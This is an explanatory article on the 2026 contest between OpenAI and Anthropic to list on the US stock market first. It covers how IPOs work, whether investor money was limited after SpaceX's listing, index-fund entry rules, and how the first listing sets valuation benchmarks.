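# The race between OpenAI and Anthropic to list on the stock market first

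## What the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026

On 29 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO) in the fourth quarter, partly to list before Anthropic. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded, makes the rival assistant Claude. Both are American frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and both were losing billions of dollars a year at the time. Both prepared to list in 2026, but OpenAI postponed its IPO in September. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment* (Nolan, 2026) called its IPO the biggest ever.

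Investors can own shares in both companies, so it is not obvious why the order of listing should matter. Most of the reasons people gave in 2026 concern particular stages of an IPO, especially the day a company's accounts become public and the day its shares start to trade.

### How an American IPO works

A company preparing to list first hires lawyers and banks. OpenAI picked two law firms, Cooley and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, according to a report in The Information that DigitalToday relayed; the choice of banks typically comes next. These banks, the underwriters, manage the offering and find buyers for the shares. Their pay is typically a percentage of the offer price, the price at which the shares sell before trading begins, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, is the federal regulator of American securities markets.)

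The company then writes a registration document on the SEC's Form S-1, which sets out its business, its accounts and the risks it sees. It may send the SEC a confidential draft first. SEC staff check the draft against the disclosure rules and send comments, and the company revises it. The staff do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. A draft does not bind the company to anything. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one, it said this gave it "the option to go public". Under the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a draft needs no signature, carries no fee and does not count as a filing, although newspapers commonly call it one.

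A company's draft filings stay confidential until it publishes its S-1. It must publish the S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the round of meetings where executives and underwriters pitch the shares to large investors. Competitors can then read the accounts too, including three years of audited figures for companies of this size. Anthropic later filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October and opened its roadshow on 10 November, after the minimum 15 days (Anthropic, 2026).

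During the roadshow, the underwriters ask investors how many shares they want and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. The company then sets the offer price on the underwriters' advice. The underwriters have conflicting interests, because a high price raises both their fee and the company's proceeds, while a low one pleases the clients who buy. At the start of its roadshow, Anthropic expected a price between $70 and $78 a share. On 18 November, the day the SEC declared the S-1 effective, Anthropic set the offer price at $83. It also gave the underwriters the standard 30-day option to buy up to 15 per cent more shares.

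Trading begins the day after the offering price is set, and the company receives that price whatever the market does. If the shares jump on the first morning, the gain goes to the investors who bought in the offering, mostly institutions and wealthy clients of the banks. Most individuals can buy only once trading starts, and few shares are available then because founders, staff and early backers often agree not to sell for a set time, typically 180 days. When demand is high, that scarcity can drive the price up steeply.

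### What the report rested on

In January OpenAI was at the very beginning of this sequence, holding informal talks with Wall Street banks, a step well short of hiring them. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* reposts the opening of the Journal's article, which attributes both the talks and the fourth-quarter target to unnamed "people familiar with the matter."

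The Journal stated outright that OpenAI had hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as corporate business finance officer, with investor relations among Gaylor's duties. A company with no public shareholders has limited use for an investor relations chief, so the two appointments lend some support to what the unnamed people said. They do not help establish the date, since a company aiming for 2027 would want the same staff.

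Oninvest's *Developer ChatGPT is rushing to IPO in 2026 ahead of Antrophic* retold the Journal's report that, according to its sources, OpenAI executives had privately voiced concern that Anthropic might list before them. This claim gave the story its headline, but it was also the least solid, because it was an anonymous account of other people's private remarks. It may well be accurate, and later events fit it, but it leaves open how many executives worried, how much, and what they thought they would lose.

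The Journal also reported that Anthropic had told financial partners it was open to listing by the end of 2026. DigitalToday wrote that Anthropic had said so publicly, but the other retellings mention only the partners. Anthropic had also been building up its finance staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first* names Andrew Zloto and the former Blackstone investor Kevin Chang among the recruits. OpenAI had made similar hires and could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was planning a listing, though Anthropic had reportedly said only that it was open to one.

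The Journal doubted that OpenAI could list by the end of the year. OpenAI had just reshuffled its management, and competition from Google's Gemini models had led it to declare a "code red" in December to improve ChatGPT. It was also heading for trial in a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, who wanted up to $134 billion in damages, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* noted.

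OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also didn't sound like he was in a hurry. The Journal recalled his remarks on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025, when he said he was zero per cent excited about being the chief executive of a public company. He was partly keen on OpenAI becoming a public company, but also thought it would be "really annoying". PYMNTS joined the two answers with an ellipsis, which makes Altman seem partly willing to do the job himself. The Journal expected Altman to hand some duties to Fidji Simo, the former head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, who ran OpenAI's product and business teams.

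### The two companies in January 2026

OpenAI had the higher valuation. Investors had last valued it at $500 billion, and it was trying to raise more than $100 billion in a private round that could value it at $830 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was in talks to invest about $30 billion of that, and Amazon up to $50 billion. Altman had said in November that the company would finish 2025 with $20 billion in revenue, a figure that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To IPO In Q4* repeated. The $500 billion valuation was 25 times that revenue, and $830 billion would be more than 41 times.

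OpenAI had reportedly committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres by 2033, but had raised about $64 billion in its whole history. The bank HSBC projected a funding gap of $207 billion by 2030, even if revenue reached $213 billion by then. These figures come from *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026), which Fortune published the day after the Journal's article. Nolan also judged that an IPO would probably add to the private round rather than replace it. The Journal's sources likewise described the round as a preliminary to the listing, but said it could take up most of the year, which is hard to reconcile with a listing in the fourth quarter.

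Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI and was seeking less money. It had set out to raise $10 billion, and the Journal's sources thought the round could exceed that. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI discusses listing in Q4 with banks* put it at $10 billion to $15 billion, at a valuation of $350 billion. Sales were climbing quickly, largely because of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software for programmers. The companies' break-even forecasts mattered most for the race to list. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. This was the comparison investors had, and it favoured Anthropic, but both dates were projections by companies that wanted to raise money, so the two-year gap is weak evidence about either business.

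### Who said that being first would help

The Journal's explanation in January for the OpenAI executives' worry was that whichever company listed first would probably attract a wide range of public investors, including retail investors (individuals investing their own money) who wanted a stake in generative AI but had no direct way to buy one. Oninvest and DigitalToday both attribute this reasoning to the Journal, and neither traces it to anyone at OpenAI, though readers could easily mistake it for the executives' own.

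Fortune took the idea further, arguing that Anthropic's earlier break-even date might make its shares more attractive, and that OpenAI could avoid this problem by selling its shares before investors could buy Anthropic's. OpenAI would then capture most of the pent-up demand for a listed "pure-play" AI company, one whose business is almost wholly AI. Nolan wrote only that this "may be" OpenAI's thinking, and OpenAI's representatives had not immediately answered a request for comment. The article also discussed staff. Employees seldom leave just before they can sell their shares, and recruits like the prospect of shares they can sell soon, but these would be reasons to list early even if Anthropic did not exist.

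The Journal also mentioned that a successful IPO could restore confidence in OpenAI's finances, after investors had begun to ask how it would pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in chips and infrastructure. A company can earn that confidence even if it lists second, provided that the first listing has not made investors more wary.

By June the argument had shifted towards a shortage of money. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, by the technology analysts at Constellation Research, counted three coming IPOs with expected valuations above $1 trillion. The analysts thought Musk's rocket company SpaceX would probably go first, which would leave Anthropic and OpenAI competing for second. Capital was limited, they wrote, and third place was a bad position from which to raise it.

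The same month, the Journal reported that banks had told both companies that the first to list could define the industry. The banks' view carries some weight because underwriters talk to the investors who would have to compare the two companies and know what those investors ask. But banks also earn fees from listings. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were likely contenders for key roles on both offerings. Pau and Muppidi's *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter* reported that bankers competing for Anthropic's business expected it to raise more than $60 billion. Each percentage point of commission on $60 billion is worth $600 million.

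A bank with a role in both listings gets paid whichever company lists first, so it has no evident motive to favour either. But it does have a motive to get both to list soon, and telling each that the first to list will define the industry is a good way to do that. Both companies heard this advice from their bankers, which is weak evidence that it was right, though it may have been.

OpenAI publicly suggested that it was in less of a hurry. In the June post that announced its confidential draft, quoted in Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*, the company said that a listing "may be a while" because some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier for a private company. It called the decision "a complicated set of tradeoffs". The post does not refute the January report, since a company that plans to list quickly has reasons not to announce it.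 But the claim that OpenAI was hurrying came almost entirely from journalists, analysts and banks.

### Three meanings of "first"

People following the contest used "first" for three different events, and the answer to who was ahead depends on which they had in mind.

Anthropic was the first to announce a confidential draft filing, and probably but not certainly the first to submit one. When it announced its draft on 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described the company as potentially leapfrogging OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own draft on 8 June, explaining that it expected the news to leak, but said only that it had submitted the draft recently, without giving a date. The public S-1 is a clearer measure of who filed first. Anthropic filed its public S-1 on 26 October, and Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, judged that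 it would beat OpenAI to the public markets.

Filing first may help the company that files second. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) that if Anthropic disclosed a great deal while OpenAI was still early in its SEC review, OpenAI could study those disclosures and adjust its own.

Most of the arguments for speed apply to being the first to trade. The company receives money from the offering only around the time trading begins, and ordinary investors can generally buy shares only from then on. A company can file first and still trade second if the market worsens or it changes its mind.

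The third meaning is the first pure-play AI company to trade, and other companies already had some claim to that title. The chip maker Nvidia and data-centre companies such as CoreWeave were already on the market, as Nolan acknowledged, and the Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong earlier that January. OpenAI or Anthropic could still become the first American company to list with the development of frontier models as its main business. The value of being first in that sense depends on whether investors wanted such a company in particular. If they had been content to invest in AI through Nvidia, or through Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell it alongside much else, then they had been meeting some of the pent-up demand that Nolan described for years, and less of it would remain for the first model developer to list in New York.

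## Investor demand, limited money and index funds

The most common argument for listing first was that investors had pent-up demand for pure-play AI companies but limited money to spend on them. The first company to sell shares would take most of that money, leaving the rest for the second.

Patrick Healy, the founder of an advisory firm, told the Wall Street Journal in June that the market had only a "limited amount of oxygen" (Lee, 2026, *Who Will Go Public First?*). He expected SpaceX to use up much of it, leaving the second company to list worse placed than the first but better placed than the third. In ION Analytics' *The AI IPO derby is off to the races*, Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, made the weaker claim that a company doesn't want to be "the last one out".

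Others doubted that money was short. An unnamed adviser in the same ION Analytics article thought investors would provide the capital because the possible returns were so large. In December 2025, The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions* put the world's listed shares at about $130 trillion. Private investment funds managed just over $20 trillion, a total that had barely grown since 2021. Yet OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in early 2026, according to Quartz's *SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic are preparing massive IPOs*. If private markets could supply that much to one company, the much larger public market seems unlikely to run out of money after one or two IPOs.

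### How investors pay for a very large IPO

Most stock funds keep little cash, so a fund that wants to buy $1 billion of a new company's shares usually has to sell $1 billion of other shares. Hogan expected fund managers to do this for the AI listings. But the buyers of those other shares need cash too. For investors as a whole, the money has to come from savings, bank deposits and bonds, or from the cash that other listed companies pay to their shareholders.

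In Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, estimated that American companies had recently been paying about $600 billion a year in dividends and spending about $1 trillion a year buying back their own shares. Shareholders have to put that $1.6 trillion somewhere, and even the largest IPOs would take only a fraction of it.

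The limited-money argument is stronger if what is limited is the room for AI in investors' portfolios, because fund managers limit how much they hold in one industry or one kind of risk. Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega-IPOs From Companies Like SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic* makes a similar point about "finite risk budgets". A manager who already owns a lot of Nvidia will probably pay for Anthropic shares by selling some Nvidia, and will then have less room for OpenAI. By this argument, a company competes most for investors' money with the rival that resembles it most.

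In *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, Braun and Larrain (2009) found this pattern in 254 IPOs across 22 emerging markets. They sorted the shares already trading in each country by how closely their returns moved with those of the newly listed company. In the month of the IPO, the shares that moved most closely with the new company's fell by about 0.7 percentage points relative to those that moved least closely. The gap was wider when the IPO was bigger and when the country's market was more closed to foreign money.

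One of the models they use to explain this is short enough to write out:

change in price = −γ × Q × σ

Here γ is investors' dislike of risk, Q is the number of new shares, and σ is the covariance between the payoffs of the old share and the new one, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Investors who buy the new share take on more of a risk they already carry through similar shares, so they will hold those similar shares only at a lower price.

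Braun and Larrain's result favours the first company to list less than it seems to, because they measured falls in shares that were already trading. If Anthropic lists first and OpenAI follows, Anthropic's shares are the closest substitute and should fall most. Anthropic keeps the cash from its IPO, but its shareholders bear the fall. The effect is also small. A fall of 0.7 per cent from Anthropic's $83 offer price is 58 cents. Braun and Larrain thought that no single IPO could have a significant effect in a large developed market, though they expected a wave of IPOs to push prices down in the same way.

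Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, give more reason to think that new shares could move even the American market. They estimate that when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, the total value of the stock market rises by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Most earlier models implied an effect about 100 times smaller. They argue that the effect is large because many funds have fixed mandates. For example, a fund that must keep 80 per cent of its assets in shares has to buy shares when a customer pays in new money. Few other funds are free to sell, so the price rises. This increases the fund's assets and therefore the value of the shares it must hold, and the price keeps rising until shares again make up 80 per cent of its assets.

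An IPO is roughly a share buyback in reverse, since investors give a company cash and get shares. Gabaix and Koijen tentatively estimate that $1 of buybacks, in place of $1 of dividends, adds about $2 to the market's value. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $167 billion. If each of those dollars took between $2 and $5 off the value of American shares, the total loss would be between $334 billion and $835 billion, or about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of a market worth roughly $72 trillion. This calculation is rough and relies on estimates that economists still dispute, but it gives little reason to think the market would have no money left for the next company.

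### The sums raised against the size of the market

Forecasters underestimated how much American IPOs would raise in 2026. In February, Goldman Sachs strategists expected $160 billion for the year, more than three times the $48 billion raised in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Strategists See US IPO Volume Surging From 2025 Levels* (2026). SpaceX and Anthropic alone exceeded that forecast.

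Companies that are already listed also sell new shares, so it is better to compare the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings with all share sales. Goldman forecast about $600 billion of sales in 2026, which Cambridge Associates put at less than 1 per cent of the American market's value. SpaceX and Anthropic would account for more than a quarter of those sales, but only about 0.2 per cent of the market's value. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* valued the market at $72 trillion and estimated that share sales in 2026 would be only slightly above their long-run average as a proportion of it.

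Stephen Gandel, a columnist at Reuters Breakingviews, went further in *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes*, which draws a comparison with 1993, when IPOs raised $31 billion and American shares were worth about $5 trillion. The same proportion of the market at the end of 2025 would be $413 billion, or more than five SpaceX offerings. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the AI listings look easier to fund than they are. The money raised in 1993 went to hundreds of businesses in many industries over a whole year. Three companies that all need money for AI computing put much more strain on the same few investors.

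Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management, who appeared with Ritter on the Goldman podcast, offered a more relevant precedent. In the 1990s the number of technology shares grew by 3 to 5 per cent a year for several years, and the market absorbed the increase. Lamont was sure that enough new supply would eventually push prices down, but didn't claim to know how much it would take.

The cash from buybacks was also becoming less dependable. Ritter expected buybacks to fall in 2026, partly because some big technology companies, including Alphabet, had started selling more shares than they bought back. By mid-June, American technology companies had raised over $270 billion from share sales of all kinds, including SpaceX's $75 billion, according to ION Analytics' *SpaceX sucks oxygen from markets as AI capital raising, bubble fears grow*. That was a record for the time of year. The market as a whole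 had plenty of money, but the investors who usually buy technology shares were being asked to buy an unusually large amount.

### SpaceX's listing

The first real test of investor demand was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite internet and AI company. It sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each and began trading on 12 June. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) reported that the sale raised $75 billion, and that the total rose to $85.7 billion when the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. The previous record was nearly $30 billion, set by Saudi Aramco in 2019.

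SpaceX offered shares to individuals in ten countries across Europe, Canada and Australia, as well as in Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO*. In the United States, the broker Fidelity let customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts take part. Investors ordered about twice as many shares as were on sale. Semafor noted that this was a lower ratio than in other technology IPOs, though remarkable for one so large.

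By 16 June, SpaceX's shares had closed more than 40 per cent above the offer price, and during the month the company was briefly worth more than $2.6 trillion. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) reported that they fell below the $135 offer price for the first time on 15 July. They ended July at $108.37, almost 20 per cent below the offer price. They later recovered, slipped to $134.72 at the end of October, and fell below the offer price again on 20 November. This was the day after Anthropic's debut, though Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price*, attributed the fall to reports that lenders had objected to Musk's plan to put AI chips into orbit.

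The summer's fall also had other causes. Investors worried about higher interest rates and about SpaceX's borrowing, which included $25 billion of bonds sold in June. They also knew that more shares could soon come onto the market. SpaceX had sold less than 5 per cent of itself, and about 640 million shares were trading. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) explained that staff and some early investors became free to sell another 911.5 million in early August. Listing first lets a company reach buyers before its rivals do, but it doesn't protect the share price from sales by the company's own shareholders.

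Did SpaceX drain demand from other companies? Some bankers and investors thought so, and pointed to smaller IPOs held around the same time:

| Company | Size of IPO | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum (quantum computers) | $1.7 billion, 3 June | Traded consistently below its offer price |
| ERock | $600 million, 9 June | Down about 13 per cent after two days |
| InstallatørGruppen (Denmark) | $162 million, 11 June | Down about 7 per cent |

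One banker told ION Analytics that many of the firm's other IPO candidates now had to aim for 2027. The chief executive of the data company Databricks called 2026 "a terrible year to go public". SpaceX plausibly took buyers and attention away from small companies, though three disappointing IPOs are weak evidence of this, since new shares disappoint for many reasons. It is much less plausible that SpaceX could do the same to OpenAI or Anthropic, because fund managers could hardly ignore them.

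Evidence conflicts on whether investors sold other shares to pay for SpaceX. Hedge funds cut their holdings in the biggest technology companies just before SpaceX began trading, according to JPMorgan data in Quartz (2026). Individuals sold more shares than they bought for three days running, which had not happened since March 2020. If individuals were raising cash for SpaceX, the shares they own most heavily should have fallen furthest, but Axios' *SpaceX IPO tests depth of retail investors' pockets* (2026) found no sign of this in a regression on S&P 500 companies with few institutional owners. A JPMorgan analyst thought individuals were instead cutting their losses on technology shares.

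That test covered only the days before the listing. Chip makers' shares fell sharply in the weeks after it, and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky and others blamed investors who had sold them to buy SpaceX. Kedrosky predicted the same would happen when Anthropic and OpenAI listed. But chip shares had risen a lot that year and could have fallen anyway.

The largest past IPOs did little lasting harm to the stock market. Goldman found that the S&P 500 typically fell about 1 per cent in the month before these IPOs, which included those of Alibaba, General Motors, Meta and Visa, and rose about 5 per cent in the month after, according to Tickmill's *Institutional Insights*. But all of them were much smaller than SpaceX's, and the index could easily have risen while the few companies similar to the newly listed one fell.

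The better evidence came in November, when Anthropic tried to raise a similar sum. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on sale, according to *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026). The public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's listing draws massive interest from S'pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026). Order books exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more. Even so, more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied got no shares at all, compared with about a third at SpaceX, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), which summarised reporting by Bloomberg.

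The largest IPO in history and the months of poor trading that followed did not stop the next company from raising about as much. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that the market had money for only one or two giants. The five months between the listings probably helped, because at the rate Ritter described, American companies pay their shareholders about $650 billion in that time, several times what SpaceX had raised. Hogan had suggested spacing out the listings so that each company got "its own market window", and five months appears to have been enough.

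Anthropic's success is weaker evidence about demand for OpenAI. SpaceX earned much of its money from rockets and satellites, so a fund could buy it and still want a company that made AI models. A fund that had already bought Anthropic might have less reason to buy OpenAI. Because OpenAI postponed its listing, no second American frontier AI company has yet tried to list after the first.

### Cerebras and individual investors

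Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is a useful test of whether investors wanted companies focused solely on AI. Its shares rose 68 per cent on their first day of trading, in May. Lamont put the typical first-day rise at 15 to 20 per cent. According to Lee, among IPOs in the previous five years that valued a company at more than $10 billion, only the design software maker Figma's had done better, with a rise of 250 per cent.

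Investors wanted more Cerebras shares than they could get, even though they had been able to buy Nvidia for years. But a first-day jump shows only that the offer price was too low for the number of shares on sale, not how many billions of dollars investors were ready to spend. Anthropic sold far more shares than Cerebras, and they rose about 17 per cent on the first day, an ordinary gain for a new listing.

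Individual investors placed more than $100 billion of orders for SpaceX shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its IPO for individual investors, which would be about $16 billion. In *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026), a PitchBook analyst called money from these investors "less sensitive to price". If that is right, the first company to reach them gets the buyers least likely to resist a high price. Individuals also have less money than institutions, so their demand may run out sooner.

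The research firm Vanda expected individual investors to buy and sell $700 million to $800 million of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading, the most for any IPO since Vanda's records began in 2012. However, their purchases exceeded their sales by only $50 million to $60 million, about half the $118 million on SpaceX's first day. Individuals may have been tiring of giant IPOs, or they may have bought less because many had already received Anthropic shares in the offering. The broker Robinhood said that every customer who wanted Anthropic shares got at least one, although demand far exceeded its allocation.

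Vanda also found that individuals sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic. Of the shares they sold, the chip maker AMD fell particularly far, but an investment firm had just announced a bet against AMD, so Anthropic's offering can't explain all of that drop. Individuals also bought far less Nvidia stock. These changes are the most direct sign that investors treated AI shares as substitutes for one another, as the stronger version of the limited-money argument requires. However, the evidence covers only one day, and the net sums were tiny compared with an $81 billion offering.

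### Index funds and the new entry rules

Index fund managers don't choose which companies to own. Their funds hold the shares in a published list, such as the Nasdaq-100, which covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. When the company that runs the index adds a share, funds that track the index must buy it, whatever the price.

New companies used to wait months to join the main indexes. With SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all preparing to list, some index providers decided that this was too slow, since an index of America's largest companies would soon be missing some of them. Nasdaq approved a faster route on 30 March, and it took effect on 1 May. A very large company can now join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, where it used to wait at least three months. Nasdaq also stopped excluding companies that had sold only a small part of themselves, and gives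 them a lower weight instead. FTSE Russell sped up its rules too. The S&P 500 did not change. Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) sets out most of the rules as they stood in November:

| Index | When a very large new company can join | Anthropic's date |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE Global and Morningstar's US indexes | After about 5 trading days | Late November (expected) |
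| MSCI | After about 10 trading days | 1 December |
| Russell 1000 | After about 5 trading days | After trading on 11 December (expected) |
| Nasdaq-100 | After about 15 trading days, if it ranks in the top 40 | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months, and only if profitable | November 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic had to wait longer than SpaceX to join the Russell 1000 and the Nasdaq-100. SpaceX joined the first about a week after its debut and the second within a month. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) explained that Anthropic listed so close to the regular December reviews that both index providers could add it then. The delay was due to this timing and not to SpaceX having listed first.

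How much index funds must buy depends on a company's *float*, the shares that the public can trade. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a float of 5 per cent, or $75 billion. If index funds own a fifth of the float of every company in an index, they need $15 billion of this one, rather than a fifth of the full $1.5 trillion. A small float also keeps the company's weight in the index small. Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up only 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of its fund for the whole American market.

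But $15 billion is a lot for the funds to buy when only $75 billion of shares are in circulation. Everyone knows roughly when the funds will buy, many holders have only just got their shares and may not want to sell, and staff and early investors mostly can't sell yet. Before Anthropic's debut, the bank Berenberg estimated that funds tracking the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of its shares in the first month. The research firm Intropic put the figure at 29 per cent of the shares sold in the IPO. Estimates for the Nasdaq-100 alone also vary widely. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) relayed a figure about half that of JPMorgan, which expected more than $12 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

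None of this money goes to the company, which has already sold its shares. It can still help indirectly, because investors will pay more in the IPO if they expect eager buyers a few weeks later. A banker told ION Analytics that none of the big AI share sales would be feasible without index funds or individuals to buy.

Buying by index funds doesn't guarantee a rising price, however. SpaceX fell about 13 per cent between joining the Nasdaq-100 and the middle of July. Traders can learn the date in advance, buy beforehand and sell to the funds, so much of the gain may come early. Anthropic's shares did rise before its index dates. They gained roughly 11 per cent on 27 November, with at least one full session left before MSCI's change took effect, and by 3 December they had reached $121.04, as MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported. Nasdaq confirmed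 the company's entry only that evening, though Bloomberg had published the likely date more than two weeks earlier. It is impossible to say how much of the gain came from index buying.

Anthropic's shareholders will also have a chance to sell before the Nasdaq-100 funds buy. Up to 303 million restricted shares could become available for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). At $121.04 each, they would be worth about $37 billion, roughly three times JPMorgan's estimate of what those funds need to buy.

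Entry to an index depends mostly on a company's size, float, time since listing and, for the S&P 500, profit, rather than on whether it listed before its rivals. If OpenAI lists in 2027 at roughly its expected size, it should qualify for the same fast routes into the indexes, and index funds will have to buy it however much Anthropic they already own. They will fund the purchase by selling a little of everything else in the index, including Anthropic. SpaceX's arrival prompted some index providers to relax their rules, which also benefited the companies that came later.

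The S&P 500 is a partial exception, because a company must have traded for 12 months before it can join. Anthropic began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI has not yet begun. But a company must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined, so listing early helps little here if the company is still losing money.

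## How the first listing sets a price for the next

Even if OpenAI finds plenty of buyers when it lists, they may not pay the price it wants. Investors will compare its shares with Anthropic's, and some bankers and advisers expected whichever frontier AI company listed first to become the benchmark for that comparison.

### Valuing a company without profits

Investors often compare established companies by their profits. If one airline's shares cost 10 times its yearly profit per share, the shares of a similar airline should cost roughly 10 times its own. A company that loses money has no profit to multiply, so investors commonly use revenue instead:

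value of B = (value of A ÷ revenue of A) × revenue of B

The part in brackets is A's revenue multiple. If A is worth $100 billion on yearly revenue of $5 billion, its multiple is 20, so B, with yearly revenue of $3 billion, should be worth about $60 billion.

The method works only if people trust company A's price. In a private funding round, a few investors negotiate the price with the company, sometimes receiving special rights as part of the deal, and that price stays fixed until the next round. Far more people trade a listed company's shares, and they do so every day. In June, an adviser told ION Analytics that whichever company listed first would "set the benchmark for AI multiples".

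A banker in the same article thought the first successful listing would also determine which measures investors use. The banker compared this to the early social-media IPOs and said investors would treat the first company as the "gold standard", which could hurt later companies that didn't resemble it.

SpaceX, which owned the AI developer xAI, listed later in June, but its price was a poor guide for the next AI listing. Investors valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion in its IPO, according to Primack, without pricing the AI business separately. An investor who thought everything except AI was worth $1 trillion was paying $770 billion for the AI business, while one who thought the rest was worth $1.5 trillion was paying only $270 billion. Nobody could tell from the share price which estimate was right. SpaceX's AI income also depended partly on Anthropic's success. *Anthropic races ahead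 of OpenAI to listing line* (Mawson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was leasing xAI's Colossus supercomputers for $1.25 billion a month.

### The contest over which measures count

The two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 look very different depending on the row:

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47 per cent | Nearly 50 per cent |
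| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12.3 times | About 2.6 times |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion, leaving out share-based pay |

Anthropic's figures come from its amended S-1, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers in detail. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from November newspaper reports of what it told investors.

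On its IPO website, Anthropic led with revenue and yearly growth. It then reported that the number of customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past 12 months had grown more than twelvefold, to over 11,900. According to Rijo, about 250 of them had brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. These are standard measures for a company that sells software to businesses, and they suit Anthropic very well.

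OpenAI's obvious strength was its large audience. A lawyer who works on share offerings told ION Analytics in June that much of the company's pitch would be about consumers and the spread of ChatGPT. By the autumn it had more than 100 million paying users. But in November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was talking about business customers. He said revenue from them had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of the total. OpenAI may have seen which measures investors were rewarding, but it also had good commercial reasons to pursue businesses whatever Anthropic did. Brockman's remarks are therefore only weak evidence that the first company to list had set the standard.

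*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cited a much-cited estimate that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models through an API, the connection that lets a customer's own software use a model. That would be nearly twice OpenAI's share. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and runs a start-up fund with it. Menlo could be right, but it gains if investors adopt this measure. Pejic pointed out that API spending also leaves out subscriptions and the AI that Google bundles into its office software and cloud services.

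Margins are harder to compare because they depend on which costs an analyst includes. The research company SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic's margins had risen from less than 40 per cent to more than 70 per cent, according to Mawson. The 70 per cent figure must leave out very large costs, since Anthropic's operating profit was only 8 per cent of revenue in the second quarter, its best.

Anthropic also had to explain a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explained that most of this loss came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it had not spent the money. Its operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. Going first meant teaching investors to look past the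 larger loss, which will help any later company with similar notes.

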